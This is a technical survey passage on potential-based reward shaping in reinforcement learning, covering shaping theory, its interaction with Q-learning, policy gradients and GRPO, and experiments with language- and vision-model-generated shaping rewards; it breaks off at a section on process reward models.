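Without shaping, a good move and a bad one earn the same reward, so the agent has to learn which is better from differences in the length of whole journeys. With $\Phi_0$, the rewards differ immediately, by 2 on average, and a good move earns 0, as expected when the potential is close to $V^*$. Shaping at half strength still gives half that difference. In all three rows, a step closer followed by a step away earns −2, so the agent can't gain by going in loops, even though single steps closer earn a positive reward in the last row.

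The learning curves show the shaped learners ahead of the unshaped one, including the learner with the half-strength potential. Ng and colleagues describe the gain as a substantial reduction in learning time. But shaping is easy on a grid, because counting squares gives a potential that is almost right everywhere. Few real tasks have such a simple measure of how much is left to do.

A harder version has flags. The agent must pick up four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal, and the state now includes which flags it already has. Distance to the goal is a poor guide here, because the route may have to lead away from it. Ng and colleagues instead counted subgoals:

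$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t,$$

where $n$ is the number of subgoals the agent has reached and $t$ an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. Four flags and the goal make five stages. The 0.5 places the agent halfway through its current stage, which is a fair guess if one doesn't look at where it stands.

If $t$ is a single number for the whole task, the potential starts at $-0.9t$, rises by $0.2t$ with each flag, and rises by the last $0.1t$ at the goal. It does not change on any other step. The shaping is then a bonus for each flag, and it needs no map of the grid. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate, $\Phi_1$. Both potentials improved learning compared with no shaping.

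The flag bonus is safe because the state records which flags the agent has, so the agent cannot collect the same flag twice. The kettle bonus lacked this protection, but a potential can supply it. Let $\Phi$ be 0.1 while the right kettle is in the cart and 0 otherwise, including at the end of the task, with $\gamma = 1$. Putting the kettle in adds 0.1 to the reward and taking it out subtracts 0.1, so eleven rounds add nothing. If the kettle is still in the cart at checkout, $\Phi$ returns to 0 and the agent loses the remaining 0.1. The bonus therefore arrives early enough to guide the search but does not change the total reward.

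## Later tests of the theorem: initial values, policy gradients and group comparison

Potential-based shaping does not change which policies are optimal, so it can help only during learning. How much it helps depends on the learning algorithm. For a learner with a table of values, shaping is equivalent to changing the table's initial values. For a policy-gradient learner, it is equivalent to changing the baseline, and in plain GRPO it has no effect.

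### A different starting table

Wiewiora compared two Q-learners that go through the same sequence of steps. One starts from a table $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives the shaping reward. The other starts from $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$ and receives only the task reward. He proved by induction that every step changes both tables by the same amount, so they always differ by $\Phi(s)$.

A corridor with two states, $x$ and $y$, and a goal beyond $y$ illustrates this. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, let each update move an entry halfway to its target, and let $\Phi(x) = 0.4$, $\Phi(y) = 0.8$ and $\Phi(\text{goal}) = 0$. The agent goes right twice, reaches the goal, and starts again from $x$.

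| Step | Shaping reward | Error (both learners) | Entry of the shaped learner | Entry of the unshaped learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ to $y$ | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 → 0.16 | 0.4 → 0.56 |
| $y$ to goal | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 → 0.1 | 0.8 → 0.9 |
| $x$ to $y$ again | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.285 | 0.56 → 0.685 |

The entries for going left still have their starting values, which are 0 and 0.4 in state $x$, so the entry for going right is higher by 0.285 in both tables. The two agents therefore also behave alike if they choose actions by the differences between entries. Wiewiora points out that nearly all the usual rules do this, including always taking the action with the largest entry, with or without an occasional random action. His result extends to Sarsa and to the backward corrections that Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle. For a small table, he recommends adding the potential to the starting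 values and leaving the reward unchanged. A continuous state space has no table to fill in, so shaping may still be useful there.

The equivalence also explains how a potential can preserve the optimal policy and still slow learning. A potential that is too low everywhere acts like pessimistic initial values, which can make the search for a goal take exponentially long. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) cites a corresponding condition for R-max, an algorithm that explores by treating unknown states as maximally rewarding. R-max remains optimistic under shaping if $\Phi(s) \ge V^*(s)$ in every state.

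### Shifting the potential to fit the start

If the potential acts through the starting values, its effect must depend on the values already in the table. Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested this in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, using the ideal potential, $\Phi = V^*$, on a 25-by-25 grid. Under this potential, the best action in each state has a shaped value of 0 and all others have negative values. A table that started at +1 or −1 still failed to converge within 100,000 steps. From +1, the agent has to try every action before it stops choosing the bad ones. From −1, the value of the first action it tries rises above those of the untried actions, so it keeps repeating that action. A start at 0 converged fast but took much longer to settle, because untried actions tie with the best one. Müller and Kudenko report that a start of 0.01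 fixed this, although by their own reasoning the value should be just below zero.

Neural networks don't have a starting table that one can easily set, so Müller and Kudenko move the potential instead. On a first visit all entries equal $Q_{\text{init}}$, and an update raises an entry only if the shaped reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$. Adding $b/(\gamma-1)$ to the potential of every non-terminal state adds $b$ to every reward except on the last step. With $r$ for the reward of an ordinary step, the choice

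$$b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}} - r$$

makes the sign of the shaping reward decide whether an entry rises.

If $r = 0$, the shift subtracts $Q_{\text{init}}$ from the potential. If $r = -1$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and the Q-table starts at zero, it subtracts 20, because a reward of $-1$ at every step forever has a discounted sum of $-20$. In Wiewiora's terms, this is equivalent to starting the table from the potential plus the value of never reaching the goal. This removes the optimism that the step penalty would otherwise create, so the agent has to rely on the potential to find its way.

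Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative for correct steps. On a 25-by-25 grid, a potential that rises evenly from 0 to 1 gains about 0.021 with each correct step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the shaping reward for such a step turns negative once the potential passes 0.4, because discounting then subtracts more than the step adds. The optimal policy is unaffected, but the shaping discourages correct steps early in learning. Müller and Kudenko therefore used potentials that grow exponentially with progress.

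The experiments tested the shift with tabular Q-learning on grids and with DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network, on two standard control problems. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole, and the potential is higher when the pole's angle is small. In Mountain Car, the agent rocks a weak car out of a valley, and the potential is higher when the car moves faster.

| Task | Reward per ordinary step | Shift $b$ from the formula | Result |
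|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a goal reward | 0 | −0.05, 0 or 0.05, for starts of −1, 0 or 1 | Only the matching shift reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps |
| Grid with a step penalty | −1 | 0.95, 1 or 1.05 | Only the matching shift helped, and its runs converged very quickly or not at all |
| Cart Pole | +1 | about −1 | Shifts of zero or below beat no shaping; with positive shifts, performance was near zero |
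| Mountain Car | −1 | about +1 | Only shifts of 0 and 1 solved the task reliably, and 1 gave the best policies |

The unlucky runs on the second grid come from the last step of an episode, where the terminal potential has to stay at 0. If a state's potential has been shifted down by 20, an agent gains about 20 by ending the episode there, whether or not it has reached the goal. Some agents reached the 250-step limit on an ordinary square and then kept returning to that square. The grid results show that the starting values matter, but they come from five training runs per setting. The potential also measured the distance to the goal perfectly, so the results don't show how the shift performs when the potential is wrong.

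### A baseline for policy gradients

REINFORCE has no table of values to start from. It weights each action by the return-to-go, and shaping changes that weight. For a rollout of $T$ steps the intermediate potentials cancel as before, which leaves

$$\tilde{G}_t = G_t + \gamma^{T-t}\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_t).$$

With $\Phi(s_T) = 0$, the shaped weight is $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$. Because $\Phi(s_t)$ depends on the state but not the action, it is a baseline and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves this for any potential that is constant over terminal states, and notes that shaping can raise the variance of the gradient estimate.

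In a simple example with one state, a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. The first action earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, and the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of the first action. If the state has potential $\Phi$, the sampled gradient is $0.5(1-\Phi)$ after the first action and $0.5\,\Phi$ after the second.

| $\Phi(s)$ | Gradient after the good action | Gradient after the bad action | Average | Variance |
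|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5625 |

A potential equal to the state's average return removes all the noise here. A potential of 3 gives 25 times the variance of the unshaped estimate, so averaging it down to the same level takes 25 times as many rollouts. Gupta and colleagues' general condition is that shaping does harm in a one-step task when the potential is more than twice the reward of every action. A high potential is therefore a bad choice here, even though it suits a tabular agent that has to explore.

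The result also means that such shaping does not solve the problem of finding a reward in the first place. If the shopping agent never buys the right kettle, its expected gradient stays at zero even with the potential of 0.1 for the cart, because the return-to-go from putting the kettle in the cart includes both the 0.1 gained at that step and the 0.1 lost at the end.

Algorithms that combine a policy with a critic, such as PPO, fall between the two cases. Suppose the critic's estimate is $\hat{V}$ and the algorithm judges an action by one step of reward plus the change in the estimate. With shaping, that quantity is

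$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\hat{V}(s') - \hat{V}(s),$$

which is what an unshaped learner would compute with the critic $\hat{V} + \Phi$. The potential can therefore help while the critic is still poor, by the same mechanism as in Wiewiora's tables. Once the critic has learned the shaped values, the two potentials cancel and the help is gone.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that designers need more freedom than potential functions allow. Their method, BARFI, trains the policy on a learned blend of the task's reward and the designer's extra reward. An outer loop adjusts the blend according to how well the resulting policy does on the task's reward alone, and can set the extra reward's weight to zero if it misleads the agent. The drawback is that this loop adds a second optimization to the policy's training.

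### What the group mean removes

Suppose we add potential-based shaping at every step of a GRPO attempt and include the discounted total in the attempt's score. Attempt $i$, with outcome reward $r_i$ and $T_i$ steps, then scores

$$r_i + \gamma^{T_i}\,\Phi(s^{(i)}_{T_i}) - \Phi(s_0).$$

All attempts start from the same request, so they share the same $\Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is 0 wherever an attempt ends, attempt $i$ has the score $r_i - \Phi(s_0)$. Subtracting the group mean removes $\Phi(s_0)$, and shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same as in the unshaped task.

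With $\Phi(s_0) = 0.3$ and two successes in eight, the scores are 0.7 and −0.3 instead of 1 and 0. Their mean is −0.05, their standard deviation is still 0.433, and the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, they all score −0.3 and still contribute nothing. This result is stronger than the one for REINFORCE because it holds in every sampled group, not only on average.

When $\gamma$ is below 1, this requires discounting the shaping rewards before adding them up. Without discounting, the total keeps an extra term of $-(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of the potentials along the way. That term differs between attempts and favors short routes or routes through low-potential states.

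We can also weight each step separately by its shaped return-to-go. With $\gamma = 1$ that weight is $r_i - \Phi(s_t)$, minus any group average, and the potential is again a baseline. It doesn't change the expected gradient, at least if we leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would depend on the sampled potentials. But it can improve credit assignment. Suppose the potential is the true chance of success, 0.25 at the start and 0.9 with the kettle in the cart. If the attempt then fails, the weights before subtracting any group average are −0.25 for the first action and −0.9 for an action taken with the kettle already in the cart, so most of the penalty falls on the stage where the attempt went wrong.

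The potential can make training favor a worse action if the method credits each step with only its immediate bonus, $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, because the later bonuses are then not there to cancel it. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and an agent in a state with potential 0.2 can choose action $a$, which leads to a state with potential 0.5 and succeeds 50% of the time, or action $b$, which leads to a state with potential 0.1 and succeeds 70% of the time. Adding the immediate bonus to the chance of success gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 for $a$ and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for $b$, so training favors $a$. The full return-to-go instead subtracts the starting potential of 0.2 from both, which gives 0.3 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, so training favors $b$.

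| Use of the shaping reward | What reaches the update at step $t$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted total in the attempt's score | $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the group mean removes | None |
| Return-to-go | $-\Phi(s_t)$ | Same expected gradient, different variance |
| Immediate bonus alone | $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ | Different expected gradient, and no guarantee |

Immediate crediting is sometimes appropriate. If the potential equals the current policy's own value function and the task gives no reward at that step, the expected bonus is $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})] - V(s_t)$, which is the advantage the method needs for credit assignment. Its safety then depends on the accuracy of $V$ rather than on the form of the bonus. The same distinction applies to progress rewards, which reward the change in predicted success, and to iStar, which derives step rewards from model probabilities.

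The papers by Grześ and by Gupta and colleagues predate GRPO, so this application is a derivation and not a published theorem, but its parts agree with their results. Grześ obtains the same total for a finite rollout, and Gupta and colleagues identify $-\Phi(s_t)$ as a state-dependent baseline. Both proofs add up the shaping rewards to the end of the episode, a step that immediate crediting leaves out. Subtracting the group mean is ordinary arithmetic. If adding a potential to the scores in plain GRPO changes training, either the potential is not zero at the end or the sum uses the wrong discount.

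### Potentials where episodes end

A non-zero potential at a terminal state can change the optimal policy as well as the training. Suppose one exit of a task gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0.9, and the potential is 0.5 at the second exit and 0 everywhere else. With $\gamma = 1$, an agent that takes the second exit collects 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, because the episode ends before the shaping term can subtract the 0.5. The agent will therefore prefer the second exit, although its original reward is 0.1 lower.

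Grześ gives a more extreme version, in which one exit has reward 0 and potential 1,000, and the other has reward 100 and potential 10. The agent then chooses the exit with reward 0 for any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1. This happens because the shaped return contains the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ for the last state $s_N$, and the agent's actions determine which state that is. Ng and colleagues had dealt with the shaping rewards for leaving a goal state, but those rewards don't determine the goal's own potential, which is part of the shaping reward for entering it.

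Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward of the final step to zero, but that only moves the problem back by one state. If the states just before the two exits have potentials of 0 and 0.5, the agent keeps the 0.5 as before. His later solution sets the potential to zero at the state where a rollout stops. The same state can keep its usual potential in rollouts that pass through it.

The rule also covers time limits. If a shopping agent runs out of turns with the kettle in its cart, the potential has to drop to 0 there too. If it stayed at 0.1, a group of eight failures, four of them with the kettle in the cart, would have scores of 0.1 and 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, here 0.05, which would turn these scores into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as in a group with four real successes. Such a bonus may well help an agent that never succeeds, but it rewards the outcome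 "kettle in the cart" and needs a separate argument that it is safe.

### Potentials that change or depend on the action

A learned potential changes during training, whereas earlier proofs had assumed that it stays fixed. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to potentials that vary over time. The shaping reward becomes

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s),$$

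where each potential has the value it held when the agent arrived in that state. If a state was worth 0.3 on arrival and training has since raised it to 0.5, the agent still gives back 0.3 when it leaves. The terms cancel as before. Using the new value for both would leave a remainder of 0.2, which could differ from one route to another.

Müller and Kudenko note that the equivalence with starting values does not carry over, because a starting table is set only once. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of adaptive methods and still describes the relation between the speed of adaptation and the stability of the learner as unresolved.

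Potentials can also depend on the action, so that a designer can favor particular actions as well as particular states. In 2003 Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan proposed $F = \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$. The shaped values are then $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$, and the subtraction can reorder the actions. If two actions are worth 1 and 0.8 and the potential is 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second, the shaped values are 0.5 and 0.8. The agent therefore has to add the potential back before it chooses an action. In a policy gradient the same potential would be a baseline that depends on the action, which changes the average gradient unless one corrects for it.

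Most advice doesn't come as a potential. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and three colleagues published a way to turn any advice reward $R^{\text{expert}}$ into a potential. The agent learns a second value function $\Phi(s,a)$ from the negated advice, $-R^{\text{expert}}$, and uses the changes in $\Phi$ as the shaping reward. Once $\Phi$ has settled, it satisfies $\Phi(s,a) = -R^{\text{expert}}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s',a')]$, so the average shaping reward equals the advice. They argued that the agent only had to correct for the initial potential $\Phi_0$, and that starting $\Phi$ at zero made any correction unnecessary.

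That would have made every extra reward safe, in conflict with the necessity half of the theorem. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, identified the error. The shaped values differ from the true ones by the current potential $\Phi_t$, so correcting by $\Phi_0$ is right only at the first step. They tested the original method on a two-by-two grid with an adviser that gave +1 for each move away from the goal. Averaged over 50 runs, it never settled on the shortest route, even with more random exploration. The earlier experiments had not exposed the flaw because they used only good advice, such as +1 for moving right or down on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal at the bottom right.

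Adding $\Phi_t$ back each time the agent chose an action restored the optimal policy. With good advice, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Positive advice makes $\Phi$ increasingly negative during training, so the agent adds back a more negative number than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which discourages the recommended actions.

Behboudian and colleagues therefore leave the reward alone. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns $Q$ from the task's reward and $\Phi$ from the advice, and picks the action with the largest

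$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a).$$

The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode until it reaches 0. The advice then has no influence, so the agent can converge to the original optimum. PIES found the optimal route on the small grid despite bad advice, and with good advice it learned faster than plain Sarsa on the large grid and on cart-pole. But Behboudian and colleagues tuned $C$ to the advice. On the small grid, the best value was 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. A designer who already knew whether the advice was good would have little need for a method that protects against bad advice.

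### Keeping a bonus that depends on actions

Fading out the advice hurts performance if the agent needs it throughout. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which agents rarely find reward without help. The extra reward came from random network distillation (RND), which gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states and is known to encourage needless risks.

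Their method, ADOPS, keeps separate critics for the game's reward and for the bonus. When the game's critic rates an action below the policy's average, ADOPS lowers the bonus, if necessary, just enough that the action's total is also below average. When the action is at least average for the game, ADOPS raises the bonus if the total would otherwise be below average. Suppose a state is worth 0.5 in game reward and 0.2 in bonus, and an action there is worth 0.4 and 0.5. The action's total of 0.9 exceeds the state's 0.7 although the action is worse for the game, so ADOPS cuts its bonus by slightly more than 0.2. If the action's total had been 0.6, ADOPS would have left the bonus alone. The proof assumes accurate critics and a learning algorithm that never converges to a policy that a small change would improve.

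The potential-based methods did poorly in the comparison. Potential-based intrinsic motivation subtracts all the agent's earlier bonuses at the last step, scaled up to undo the discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, this final penalty can reach the order of $10^{19}$. The agent learned to stand still and never scored. Generalized reward matching, which subtracts each bonus sooner, did significantly worse than RND alone (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031 for its two versions, 10 runs each). PIES, which Forbes and colleagues adapted to scale the bonus directly, did well at first but got worse as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and it never recovered. Its final gap to RND was just short of significant (p = 0.059).

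All three versions of ADOPS ended above RND on average and significantly above PIES, with 20 runs each. Only ADOPES, a hybrid that phases in the correction as the critics improve, beat RND significantly (p = 0.038), and that result would not be significant after adjusting for the three versions tested. The experiment is stronger evidence against the potential-based methods in long episodes than for ADOPS over an uncorrected bonus. It covers only one game.

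## Shaping rewards written by language and vision models

People who understood the task designed most of the potentials and bonuses described so far. A pretrained language model also contains useful knowledge, such as that a locked door needs a key, so it can supply the extra reward for an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. Some researchers let the model write the reward function freely as code. Others only ask it which states look closer to the goal and turn its answers into a potential. A mistake in freely written code can change which policy is best, but if the theorem's conditions hold, a mistake in a potential should only slow learning.

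### Reward functions as code

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, used 13 tasks, nine in grid worlds and four with simulated robots. In the grid world DoorKey, for example, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, a text description of each task and had it write a Python function that computes the reward at each step from facts such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. The function can also store information during an episode, such as whether it has already given a bonus for fetching the key. An agent then learns from this reward with PPO.

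One reward function for DoorKey gave 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved about 5% of episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving forward forever yields a return of up to 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, while reaching the goal gives at most 1 and ends the episode. Wang and colleagues call this problem, which also appeared in the bicycle example, reward flooding. The other common failure was code that contained errors about the environment, such as the wrong number for an action. More rarely, a function's rewards were too small to make a difference.

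Their repair procedure treats the reward function as a program with a bug:

1. Train an agent on the current function for 500 episodes, and stop revising if it succeeds at least 95% of the time.
2. Otherwise look for symptoms. A mean reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggests flooding, and values below 0.1 for both suggest that the shaping is too weak.
3. Send the language model its old code, the training results, the diagnosis and a standing list of mistakes to avoid, and ask for a new function.
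4. After at most three revisions, train a new agent for 3,000 episodes.

In one DoorKey run, the first function gave one-time rewards of 0.2 for getting the key and 0.25 for opening the door, plus 0.01 for every step the agent held the key. Success in the short training runs rose from 29% to 67% and then 78%, and the final agent reached 99%. The final function had no bonus for holding the key and penalized the agent for staying in place for more than 60 steps.

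The table gives success rates over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | First version of the code | Repaired code | Reward written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

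The code helped most on tasks that had clear milestones and that the unaided agent rarely solved. On LavaGap and FourRooms, where the plain reward already worked some of the time, the generated rewards lowered the success rate even after repair.

The diagnosis contributed less to the gain on DoorKey and KeyCorridor than the table suggests. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the model which mistakes to avoid. When the language model received only the training results, the revised functions reached 68.6% and 11.5% respectively. Adding the standing list of mistakes, still without a diagnosis, raised these to 87.6% and 70.7%. Wang and colleagues then put that list and full documentation into the first prompt and tested three language models on both tasks. Repair produced no statistically significant gain in any of the six cases after correction for multiple tests, and on KeyCorridor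 Haiku's repaired functions did slightly worse than its first attempts (46.5% against 52.1%).

The diagnosis can also make the shaping function worse. Two of the robot tasks reward running speed and have no success signal, so the recorded success rate was always zero while the mean reward was around 2,000. The check therefore reported reward hacking in every round, and the language model removed useful parts of its own function. On the one-legged hopper, agents trained on the revised function had an average return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained without any shaping for the same total number of episodes.

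Wang and colleagues state that their rewards do not guarantee policy invariance. A one-time bonus prevents loops but can still reward a detour. In DoorKey the bonus is harmless because every solution needs the key.

### Turning image comparisons into a potential

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) show a vision-language model two camera images of a robot arm and a text goal such as "Open a drawer", then ask in which image the goal is better achieved. The model can also answer that there is no difference. After an initial period of unguided exploration, they collect 20 of these answers as labels every 4,000 steps, using images from the agent's experience.

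A second network learns a score $u$ for each image from these labels. It models the probability that image $i$ beats image $j$ as $\operatorname{sigmoid}(u(i) - u(j))$, where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The potential is

$$\Phi(s) = 0.9 \cdot \operatorname{sigmoid}(u(s)),$$

and zero at terminal states. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, so reaching the goal still earns a positive reward after shaping. Whenever the scores change, the method recomputes all stored shaping rewards, so the learner always trains on a single potential.

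Müller and Kudenko tested their potential on four tasks from Meta-World, where a robot arm handles an object on a table, and three from Franka Kitchen, where the arm has more joints and the scene is cluttered. The task reward is 1 for each step with the object in its goal position and 0 otherwise. The labels came from small open models with 16 and 8 billion parameters. They compared their potential with the task reward alone, with a hand-designed dense reward, and with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score directly as a reward. They also added the task reward to RL-VLM-F to make the comparison fair. Each result comes from five training runs.

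| Task | Correct labels | With the potential | With the score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | Better than task reward alone | Similar gain |
| Top burner | 70.2% | Better | Hindered learning |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Better | Hindered learning |
| Button press | 59.4% | Better, and ahead of the human design | Hindered learning |
| Window open | 54.7% | Better | Similar gain |
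| Door open | 48.5% | Slightly better | Below task reward alone |
| Drawer open | 47.7% | Slightly better | Below task reward alone |

Always choosing the same side would give 49.5% correct labels, so the potentials in the last two rows were built on almost no information. Both methods learn from the same kind of labels, so this is the most direct evidence that the potential form protects against bad labels. Some of the harm from the direct score may come from slow learning rather than a changed optimum, because if that score also lay between 0 and 1, as the shared settings suggest, an agent earned at least 1 per step at the goal and at most 1 anywhere else.

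### Inconsistent answers and consistent mistakes

Lin's (2025) master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, explains how a learned potential can tolerate so many wrong labels. Lin asks a language model to rank pairs of successive states, trains a score $u$ on the rankings, and rewards the agent with the change in score, $u(s_t) - u(s_{t-1})$.

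Suppose the model sees the same pair many times and ranks state $a$ above state $b$ in a fraction $p$ of its answers. With $d = u(a) - u(b)$, the training loss for this pair is

$$-p \log \operatorname{sigmoid}(d) - (1-p) \log\big(1 - \operatorname{sigmoid}(d)\big).$$

The loss is smallest when $\operatorname{sigmoid}(d) = p$, which gives $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the fraction of answers that prefer one state and $d$ is that state's score minus the other's. If the answers split evenly, the two scores are equal and the agent gets no reward for moving between the states. At 60% agreement the difference is 0.41, and at 90% it is 2.2. Contradictory answers therefore make the reward uninformative rather than misleading. If the score itself were the reward, an agent moving between two states that both score 3 would still receive 3 at every step.

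The argument applies only when the model's answers are inconsistent. If the model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, the difference is −2.2, and the reward favors the wrong move as strongly as it would favor the right one if the model were right 90% of the time.

Lin tested repeated queries on a grid with two locked doors, using correct rankings with random errors added. At 60% accuracy, agents trained on one ranking per pair earned no reward, while those trained on ten came close to the optimum. Random errors are the easy case because they average out, but repetition also helped with real answers from Mixtral, a language model that ranked 60% to 76% of pairs correctly on the grids. On all four tasks tested, agents learned faster and reached higher final rewards with five queries per pair than with one.

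In the hopper task, the harder case, Lin's prompt asked the models to compare the robot's speed in two states, and the weaker models then favored moving faster over simply moving forward. With these models' rankings, the change in score worked less well as a reward than the score itself. Asking again would not correct this kind of mistake.

On the Meta-World tasks, the vision-language model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, whatever the images showed. Müller and Kudenko draw the pairs in random order, so this bias is equally likely to raise or lower each image's score. The bias therefore reduces the differences between scores, which weakens the potential but doesn't reverse it.

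Lin's reward is not strictly potential-based shaping. It has no discount factor in front of the new score, so a loop can earn a small net reward. It also replaces the task reward, so nothing corrects the agent if the score does not match the goal. Lin adds a per-step penalty in most tasks to prevent reward hacking.

To test how wrong labels affect learning when the task reward remains, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with exact labels for the door task and flipped a fixed share of them. They trained 20 agents at each level of accuracy. With fewer than half the labels correct, agents tended to do worse than unshaped ones early in training, but they eventually learned the task even when every label was wrong. Shaping sped up learning at 60% accuracy and above. The theorem guarantees that agents eventually recover from wrong labels, but it doesn't limit how long this takes.

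Even the agents with entirely wrong labels ended up doing better than the unshaped ones. Müller and Kudenko suspect that shaping improved exploration in general. One possible mechanism is a small step penalty. If the average potential stays around 0.45, shaping with $\gamma = 0.99$ subtracts about 0.0045 from the reward at every step. The shaped agents also stored their last 200,000 steps for training, while the unshaped ones stored a million. I would not conclude from this comparison that wrong labels are useful.

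### Where the guarantee has gaps

The guarantee requires a potential of zero wherever an episode ends. Müller and Kudenko build this into their definition, but it matters little in their experiments because episodes stop only at a time limit of 500 or 280 steps. Even if the full potential of 0.9 remained at step 280, discounting it back to the start of the episode would reduce it to 0.05, whereas an agent that reaches the goal in 50 steps earns more than 50 in the same episode.

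The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state. Here the potential uses one camera image, while the policy uses a list of 18 or 59 numbers. The shaping rewards still cancel along the actual sequence of states, whatever the agent sees, as long as the image depends only on the simulator's state. But a single image cannot show how fast the arm is moving, and the arm may hide the object, so the potential is a worse guess than it could be.

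Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, claim the same guarantee for a different kind of potential. A language model first splits the task into subgoals. It then reads a text description of the state $s$ and rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal $g$. The potential $\Phi(s,g)$ is this rating times a constant $c$, and the shaping reward is

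$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g).$$

They argue that the optimal policies stay the same under any bounded error in the ratings, and confirm this for four potentials on a three-state task.

The proof assumes that the task never ends, but the three-state task does. The check keeps a potential at the terminal state, which changes the shaped values. Going straight to the end returns 0.9 without shaping. With a potential of 1 everywhere, Hounwanou and colleagues report a shaped value of 0.71, which is the unshaped return minus the starting potential plus the discounted terminal potential (0.9 − 1 + 0.81). With a terminal potential of zero, the value would be −0.1. The four potentials happen to leave the best policy unchanged, but in a task with several exits, a high potential at the wrong exit could change it, as in Grześ's example.

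The shaping terms also fail to cancel when the subgoal changes. Suppose the agent completes a subgoal with a rating of 1, and the next subgoal starts with a rating of 0.1. The agent receives $\gamma c$ on arrival but loses only $0.1c$ when it leaves, so it keeps most of the bonus, even if the task did not need that subgoal. Using the new subgoal in the first term, $\gamma\Phi(s',g') - \Phi(s,g)$, would restore the cancellation.

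This potential has no learning results yet. Rating every state on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks, so Hounwanou and colleagues set $c = 0$ in their only trained agent and gave it just the subgoals. Over three runs each, this agent solved 9.3% of DoorKey episodes and plain PPO solved 28.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The agent never got past its first subgoal because the completion checker searched for phrases such as "unlock the door", while the language model had written plans like "Move down to reach the wall".

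## Scoring each reasoning step in mathematics

When the policy is a language model solving a mathematics problem, each action is a step of the written solution, usually a line or a paragraph. A process reward model (PRM) is a second language model that reads the problem and the solution so far and scores the latest step, typically between 0 and 1. This reward is pointwise because the PRM scores each step without comparing it with another attempt.

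Developers first built PRMs to choose the best of many finished solutions, and they work well for that. Training a policy on the scores is harder, because developers must decide how to turn the step scores into a return.

### Labels from people and from sampled continuations

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a PRM at OpenAI on human judgments. Labelers read solutions by a model built on GPT-4 and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step could be a technically valid but poor suggestion. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A PRM learns little from obvious blunders, so the labelers mostly saw solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. In a smaller simulation, selecting solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

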